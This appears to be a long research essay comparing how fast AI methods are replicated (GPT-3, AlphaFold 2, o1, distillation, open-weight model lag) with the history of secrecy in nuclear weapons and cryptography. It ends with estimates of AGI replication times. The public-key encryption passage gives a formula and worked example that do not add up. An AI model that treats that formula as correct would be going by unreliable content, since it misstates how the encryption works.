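If compute still accounts for most of frontier performance, a company protects little of its lead by hiding its methods. A rival with more chips could overtake it using published methods. Secrecy would matter more for keeping existing capabilities away from groups with small budgets, because methods make the most difference to small models. With methods sixty times as efficient, a group with enough compute for 10^22 operations would get a result that otherwise takes 6 × 10^23.

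If Kaplan is right about the present, methods are worth much more to a serious competitor. Many companies and governments could afford 10^26 operations, so they may be behind the frontier mainly because they lack know-how. backslashN worries that this undermines proposals to let everyone publish algorithms while inspectors monitor the large data centres.

However, Kaplan's claim is about better algorithms in general, many of which are public, including most of those in the K2 team's models. Nobody has published a figure for how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's efficiency comes from unpublished methods, but both companies act as if the share is substantial. Anthropic redacted evidence that could help competitors, and Pachocki wrote that publishing even OpenAI's prediction scores "took some consideration", because rivals can use them to see where the company stands.

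Reasoning models suggest that a method can be valuable without being secret. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. He suggests that both accelerations may come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would mean that Anthropic needed about a year longer to get the full benefit of an approach everyone in the industry knew about. The other common explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI agents had begun to speed up its research.

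Because scale-dependent methods help well-equipped developers most, keeping them secret hinders other large developers more than it keeps small groups away from AI. A thief with little compute may not recognise their value, since a technique that works very well at 10^25 operations can look useless in a small-scale test.

A secret advantage also loses its value as public methods improve. If public methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, they match a tenfold private advantage in about 22 months. If they become six times as efficient each year, they match it in about 15 months. To stay ahead for longer, a company has to keep finding new methods as well as guard the old ones.

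## How quickly have AI advances been reproduced?

Rivals can also remove a developer's advantage by building the same thing themselves. They reproduced the language model GPT-3 in 23 months and the reasoning model o1 in just over four, and they nearly reproduced the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 in about seven. Of the three, GPT-3 took the longest even though it had the most detailed published paper, so something other than publication must have determined the speed.

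### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. The paper gave the model's dimensions and main training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. It identifies Meta, which published OPT-175B in May 2022, as the first group to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3.

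Meta took most of its model's dimensions and settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that this reduced the risk of an unstable training run. NVIDIA's public Megatron-LM code supplied the starting values for the weights and a method of splitting the model across chips. Most of the training text came from existing public collections. When given no worked examples in the prompt, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks and did worse on three, while results on the other three were too erratic to compare.

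Meta's team had to learn the rest while training the model, which took about two months on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's prediction error rose sharply, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a simpler rule for adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they changed back. Meta then released its logbook, so later teams could read about these problems in advance.

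Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including experiments, with a core team of 25. For Meta's replication, the estimates are $1.7 million, $6 million and 11 people. Better chips account for much of the saving, and public tools and papers also made the job easier. Money could partly substitute for skill. With a total computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it, because they could have afforded some failed attempts. These figures are rough, and the estimate of OpenAI's total ranges from $15 million to $130 million.

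Compute was the main obstacle for most groups, followed by engineering expertise. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3, but the largest model it had released by then had 20 billion weights. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers but, in Cottier's judgement, didn't know that such a model would be so useful or that making models larger would improve them so predictably. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up imitation than donated compute or open-source software did. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another group would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

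### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In November 2020 it easily beat the other entrants in CASP14, a blind test held every two years. DeepMind outlined the program at the CASP14 conference but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. That day, an academic team led from the University of Washington published its own version, RoseTTAFold.

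In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), Baek, DiMaio and colleagues list five things they knew about AlphaFold 2 from the conference. It started from the aligned sequences of related proteins instead of statistics derived from them. It used attention, passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein, and adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind had also trained the whole network together, from the final shape back to the input.

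The team did not know how DeepMind had connected these parts, so it tried many arrangements. One added a third track, which worked on the three-dimensional coordinates at the same time as the sequence and the distance map, whereas AlphaFold 2 dealt with the coordinates only at the end. The three-track network was the best the team tested, so trying to copy AlphaFold 2 without many of its details also produced a new idea.

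RoseTTAFold joined a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, less than six months after the conference, and outperformed every other server in it over the next five weeks. But it never equalled AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives average accuracy scores on the CASP14 proteins, read off a graph, of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It also estimates that the academics used about half as much training compute, though this depends on how efficiently their chips ran. Baek and colleagues thought the difference in accuracy might be due to their limited hardware, DeepMind's design, or DeepMind's use of several chips for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip for a smaller protein, after searching for related sequences.

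### o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training recipe and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but it announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights and a paper on its methods, on 20 January 2025.

DeepSeek had most of what it needed before OpenAI's announcement. It had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, early in 2024 and was finishing DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, most of them for the base model, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. It also warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

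Other companies followed within months. Anthropic may have reimplemented the idea about two weeks after the announcement, according to a rumour that Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard and finds believable. If the rumour is true, a company with chips, engineers and a good base model needed little more than the news that the approach worked. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so outsiders would have seen no sign of the replication for months.

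Those who copied GPT-3 had to find the compute and be persuaded that the project was worth the money. By late 2024, several companies had large data centres, strong base models and strong incentives to move fast. This probably explains the faster replication better than any difference in what OpenAI disclosed. However, all three cases are successes, and people rarely write about failed replications.

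### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure lag, the time between when any model first reaches a given capability and when a model from a second group does. The second group is usually open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and plots two lines over time, one for the best model of any kind and one for the best open-weight model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

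The scores are noisy, so Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126 and counts as having caught up after about 14 months. The average lag to October 2025 was about three months (the detailed estimate is 3.5, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3). Epoch AI used a slightly different calculation for January to May 2026 and got four months. The increase may not be real, because the range on the earlier figure is so wide.

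Lags in particular skills are often longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the latest results with those from 2025.

| Measurement | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
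|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber skills | models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

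AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

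A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 did not match them, so the figure of four to seven months excludes them. It covers only levels that open models have already reached, and nobody can know the lag for a new capability until someone reproduces it.

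The measured lag also depends on which tests an index includes and how catching up is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind the first closed model at its level. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed models to reach DeepSeek-V3's level were OpenAI's first reasoning models, in September 2024, which makes the lag about three and a half months. Epoch AI's four-month lag for early 2026 becomes six months if an open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

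### What else affects the lag?

The lag depends on several things besides the time that knowledge takes to spread. One is benchmark tuning, in which a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a public test, raising its score more than its general ability. This is harder with a private benchmark, whose questions the developer hasn't seen. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Some of this difference may come from the testing, since people with private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the score.

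Users notice something similar. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), by the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that closed models are usually more robust and useful than open models with the same scores. In another Interconnects article, Lambert says that open models are very far behind on two tests of unfamiliar problems but do unexpectedly well on many others. The lag in everyday work is therefore probably longer than public benchmarks show.

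Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. The size of the error depends on when one starts counting. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, a gap of four months, which is as long as the average lag. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher, an older model, nine months sooner.

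How quickly a rival catches up also depends on its compute. A developer can understand a method completely and still have to wait for chips, so a long lag doesn't prove that the method is still secret. Staff who change jobs may bring unpublished methods with them. A developer can also get some of a leading model's abilities by distillation.

### Distillation

The developer of a weaker model, the "student", collects many questions and tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", through the same paid interface that ordinary customers use, and saves the answers. If the answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, it throws away the wrong ones. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, as in pretraining.

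In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next word. If the teacher assigns 70% to one word and 25% to another, the student learns that both are reasonable, which it could not learn from the chosen word alone. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they get less information from each answer.

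Distillation can work with little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI puts the total at about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax alone allegedly had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, or perhaps 100 billion tokens. Some kinds of distillation use far more data. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the larger one. Epoch AI thinks outsiders with only ordinary access to a leading model would find this method much harder to copy.

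DeepSeek's experiment gives some idea of how much ability a student model can acquire. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
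| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but is more than 20 points behind on the other two tests. Epoch AI converted the results into compute and found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. So a developer that wants one narrow skill can save far more compute than one that wants a good general model.

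The evidence on general ability is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, yet in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. From these examples, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation gives a severalfold reduction across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

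Distillation also has limits that better data won't remove. The student model usually needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks, because it has to learn from its own mistakes as well as from the teacher's successes. Distillation depends on access to the teacher, and the teacher's owner can restrict the best model to chosen customers or not release it at all.

### Why copying does not close a tenfold gap

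Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that developers in their position can make up the difference by copying. If both sides adopt the same improvement, the gap in compute remains tenfold, so copying helps the smaller developers catch up only if they benefit more from it. The leading companies copy too. They read the papers that open developers publish, and researchers move between the two groups in both directions.

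Copying also takes time and compute. A developer that understood all of a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. In practice, it also has to find out by experiment which methods work. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the results of other people's experiments.

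Poorer developers are also unlikely to make up the difference with their own ideas. Richer companies can test more ideas, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek has invented some excellent methods, and its shortage of chips gives it a reason to take risks on unusual ones. But reasoning models, one of the rare inventions large enough to offset a tenfold gap, came from OpenAI.

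Progress in the whole field's methods seems to explain only part of how open models stay within a few months of the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress from the previous section, the field's methods would have improved about 2.3-fold between the two releases, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. Distillation could account for most of that factor, as could tuning to benchmarks, good ideas at Moonshot or an overestimate for GPT-5. If distillation is the main cause, open models keep up partly because the leading companies sell access to their own models, and they would fall further behind if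 those companies stopped.

Epoch AI's argument is about competition at the frontier. A developer that only wants to reach a fixed level of ability is in a much better position, because it doesn't matter that the leader has moved on, and every month compute gets cheaper, public methods improve and teacher models get stronger. The same applies to people who only want to run a model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

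## How long have secret designs stayed secret in other fields?

AI developers have usually caught up with each other within months. Secrets in nuclear physics and cryptography lasted longer. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years. British government cryptographers found an encryption method about three and a half years before academics did. IBM knew a powerful code-breaking technique about 16 years before anyone published it.

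### The physicists' self-censorship

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, the process could sustain itself as a chain reaction and perhaps power a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject before Germany learned too much. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

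Only two groups were then doing the crucial experiments, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In March the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers, and Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Under the plan, physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

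Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. The team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power if someone else published first, and it had seen a news release that wrongly credited an American laboratory with its discovery. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

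Szilard had more success in 1940, with war under way in Europe. Columbia kept secret Enrico Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor). Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists then published the first step of that route, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Someone reviewing AI papers one at a time could easily make the same mistake. After protests over the Berkeley paper, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government involvement.

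The carbon result is the best evidence that this secrecy delayed anyone. German physicists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But secrecy about an easier result would have made little difference, because groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator.

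The halt in publication also revealed that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already urged military work on atomic energy, citing recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. Soviet scientists therefore already had the idea, and they learned from the missing articles that other countries took it seriously.

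### After Hiroshima

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. Six days later the United States released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the general principles and the ways of producing plutonium and enriched uranium, but left out the bomb's design. In 1946 the army also asked for the release of research that physicists had withheld during the war, stating that "there is much that can be disclosed at the present time" (APS News, 2024).

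The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Britain's first test came seven years after the American one, France's 14 and a half, China's 19 and India's nearly 29. These intervals are a poor measure of how long the secret lasted, because spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, while the later countries started late or took years to produce their plutonium or uranium. Many countries that could have built a bomb never tried. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are still only nine.

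Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six technology races: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The second country was never more than about five years behind the first, and in human spaceflight it was less than a month behind. But the first two countries were always the United States and the Soviet Union, which were spending enormous sums to beat each other. China, the third country to launch an astronaut, did not do so until 2003.

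Bostrom asked whether leads of this size could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) disagreed about the American case. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

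### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment to find out how far newcomers could get with public information. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of them had worked on nuclear weapons, and they could read only unclassified literature. They could ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and tests, but only in writing. The managers worried that the staff's facial expressions might give hints, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records.

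The team had a first complete design by December 1965 and a final one a year later. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years. The physicists could have finished much sooner with a uranium "gun", which fires one piece of uranium into another. They chose plutonium implosion, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. After a hypothetical test in April 1967 and a long round of secret briefings, James Frank, who had managed the technical side, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough to fit in a lorry.

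The censored records leave some doubt about how good the design was. Two Livermore experts wrote a critique, and the Nuclear Museum notes that the laboratory's own calculations, made with software the team didn't have, differed from the team's. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read 20 years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

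The experiment covered only the design. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out that a design is very far from producing the plutonium, casting the explosives and assembling the device without killing oneself. Livermore estimated that making the plutonium would cost $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. The main idea behind that weapon stayed out of print until 1979, when the US government failed to stop a magazine from publishing it. By then, four other countries had worked it out.

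### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a bomb-maker needs tacit knowledge, picked up by working with experienced designers, as well as written designs. They conclude that if the designers all stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them later would partly have to invent them again.

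Their evidence includes the history of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first bombs. In an article for The Independent, they write that the physicists expected most of the difficulty to be in producing the plutonium and uranium. One future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

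In the Nth Country Experiment, three beginners produced a credible design from documents. This is a good objection to the claim that design requires an apprenticeship, but the beginners never had to make anything. They also had some difficulty with the design itself. In late 1965 they expected to finish their calculations in "a month or two", but the work took about another year. Frank thought they suffered from having no colleagues to whom they could explain and defend their ideas.

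The national programmes don't show how much delay tacit knowledge causes. Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it had to build reactors first. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a partial list of what a new nuclear state needs, including chemists, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A shortage of any of these would look much the same from outside as a shortage of skill.

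### Public-key encryption

Cryptography is a cleaner test of secrecy because its designs can be used without factories. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Public-key encryption removed that requirement. The recipient publishes one number for encrypting messages and keeps the numbers needed to decrypt them private.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. To encrypt a message M, the sender calculates

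C = M^N (mod N)

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With P = 3 and Q = 11, N is 33, and the message 2 becomes 2^33 (mod 33) = 8. The recipient, who knows the primes, can work out that the decrypting power is 7, and 8^7 (mod 11) = 2. With primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who knows N can't feasibly find P and Q.

Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates of the secret reports and their open counterparts. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in April 1977, a little under three and a half years after Cocks described a special case of it. Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, had found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. He wrote it up internally in August 1976, well after he thought of it,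 and Diffie and Hellman published almost the same method that November.

GCHQ kept its role secret until 1997, so the documents stayed secret for more than 20 years, but the ideas in them stayed secret for only three to six. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ and the academics had made the invention in parallel. The academics also went further. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that GCHQ had not thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because the military had no obvious need for them. Ellis says that GCHQ had also not anticipated schemes based on the "knapsack problem", though these turned out to be weak. Secrecy therefore deprived GCHQ of contributions from outsiders, who found uses for the method that its inventors had missed.

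### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM's secret lasted much longer. Around 1974 its researchers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and published in full. They chose its internal tables to resist an attack now known as differential cryptanalysis, but did not disclose that reason.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, describes how the attack works. The cipher repeatedly combines the message with a secret key by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker encrypts two messages, a and b, and looks at the difference between them. Since

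(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

the unknown key k cancels out. The differences then pass through the tables, which don't treat them evenly. In one DES table, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference in eight cases out of 32, when an even spread over the 16 possible outputs would give two. By following such patterns through many rounds, an attacker can work back to the key.

IBM kept the method secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, because it would work against many other ciphers. Outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables hid a deliberate weakness, and they found some of the design rules by reverse engineering. A 1988 paper included parts of the attack. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon published several papers on it.

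The DES tables were public from 1977, so outsiders lacked only the idea of looking at differences. Far fewer people worked on cryptography outside governments then than now, and they had no sign that a general attack existed. IBM's long lead may therefore be unusual, or it may be more typical than it looks, since historians can't count the secrets that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed.

### How common is independent discovery?

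For most discoveries, nobody else seems to be close to finding the same thing. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews studies of scientific papers and estimates that a researcher has a 2–3% chance of being beaten to a typical result. In structural biology, where a central database records finished work before publication, more than one team independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. If an idea has a chance p of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it within t years is (1 − p)^t. At 2–3% a year, an idea that its discoverer abandons has a 54–67% chance of not being rediscovered within 20 years.

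Ideas that people expect to be important attract much more competition. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. For such ideas, Clancy uses an illustrative 10% chance of discovery each year. At that rate, there is only a 12% chance that nobody finds a given idea within 20 years, and a 50% chance that someone finds it within about six and a half years.

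Major inventions have an even stronger record of duplication. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one inventor had described a workable idea or tried to build it, and in 72 cases more than one succeeded or came close. The rate hardly varied between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. The sample contains only famous inventions, and Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, so these figures don't apply to ordinary technical improvements. Potter found in a later survey, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), that most inventions could not have come much earlier than they did. That would help explain the duplication, because once the last missing piece is available, many people can use it.

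Separation also changes what researchers look for. In the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. A group cut off from its rivals' methods may find the obvious ones quickly but miss others for decades.

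### How AI compares

| | Atomic bomb | Public-key encryption | Differential cryptanalysis | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | None | Large numbers of advanced chips |
| Competent groups | A few in 1939, more after 1945 | Few | Few | Several at the frontier, many just behind |
| Size of the secret | Several discoveries and a lot of engineering | A few lines | One idea and its details | Short techniques within a very large recipe |
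| Success visible from outside | Yes | No | No | Usually, once a product is on sale |
| Time until others had it | 4 years | 3–6 years | 14–16 years | 4–23 months for GPT-3 and o1 |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but they are a weaker barrier. Companies sell them for ordinary business, and better algorithms reduce the number needed for a given result. No comparable advance cuts the plutonium needed for a given explosion by two-thirds every year. A government that controls chips could probably slow a rival, as control of plutonium did, but it would have to keep tightening the limit.

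AI secrets are harder to keep than any of the others because of the number of groups involved. In 1939 Szilard needed the agreement of only a few laboratories, and one refusal was enough to defeat him. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts a handful of companies and two superpowers in the AI race. Many more teams can test ideas on a smaller scale. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance a year of finding a given technique, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would find it within a year. Real groups' chances are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and hire from one another, but they are also likely to be looking for the same things.

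A single AI technique is like Cocks's formula, which a person could memorize and take elsewhere. A complete training recipe is more like the bomb, because it has many parts and requires a lot of skill that isn't written down.

Rivals can tell from a greatly improved model on sale that such a model is possible, just as other governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. A cheaper training method may leave as little trace as IBM's reasons for choosing the tables in its cipher. A developer could also keep its best system for internal use, as GCHQ did with its encryption. Outsiders would then have to look for indirect signs, such as the absence of articles on nuclear fission that Flerov noticed. A similar drop in publication would be hard to spot in AI today, because the leading companies already publish little about how they train their models.

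## How quickly would a complete AGI design be replicated?

If a competitor had the first AGI's complete design and as many chips as the developer, it could probably build its own AGI in about six months. If it knew only that someone had succeeded, it might take 8 to 17 months. With the design but a tenth of the chips, it would probably need 18 to 30 months. Nobody has built AGI, so these are rough calculations based on how long each step takes for today's models.

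### The steps

A competitor first has to learn that AGI is possible, which could happen long after the first success. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), leading models spend months in internal use before release, and a company has a strong reason to withhold an AI that speeds up research, since releasing it would speed up rivals' research too. The competitor then has to reconstruct the method, obtain enough chips, and carry out the main training run, post-training, and testing.

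Some of these steps can overlap. A company can order chips while its researchers work out the method, and build its reinforcement learning tasks while pretraining is under way. It can also test saved versions before the run ends. But it can't start the main run before it has settled the design, or finish post-training before it has a base model. A company that already has a suitable base model can skip most of the wait, as DeepSeek did when it followed o1. But existing base models might be useless for an AGI with a very different design.

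A leak of the design would remove most of the work of reconstructing it. If the leak included code, settings and records of failed experiments, it would also save much of the compute that developers spend on experiments. It wouldn't supply chips or shorten the training run. Engineers would also have to get the design working on their own equipment, which could be difficult because several large companies design their own chips. Some training problems would probably recur, since even the K2 team, working with its own design, had to go back to an earlier version 40 times.

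### Three competitors

Suppose that the first developer announces its success, that the main run takes three months on its chips, and that post-training and testing take another month or two. The times for reconstructing the method are guesses informed by the replications of o1 and AlphaFold 2.

| | Equal compute, full design | Equal compute, news only | A tenth of the compute, full design |
|---|---|---|---|
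| Getting the method working | 1–2 months | 4–12 months | 1–2 months, during the wait |
| Waiting for better efficiency | none | none | 15–25 months |
| Main training run | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Post-training and testing | 1–2 months | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| Total | 5–7 months | 8–17 months | 19–30 months |

The estimate for the competitor with equal compute and the full design is close to a minimum because it assumes the first full training run works. A failed run could add months.

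News of an AGI breakthrough is useful to competitors even if they don't know how it was done. Epoch AI describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same, and they put much more effort into trying. Competitors that were already close might need less than four months to work out the method. But if AGI depended on an idea that nobody else was close to finding, replication could take far longer than 12 months.

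The competitor with a tenth of the compute has to wait until better methods reduce the requirement tenfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls to 1/g^t of the original after t years. Setting g^t equal to 10 gives

waiting time in years = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

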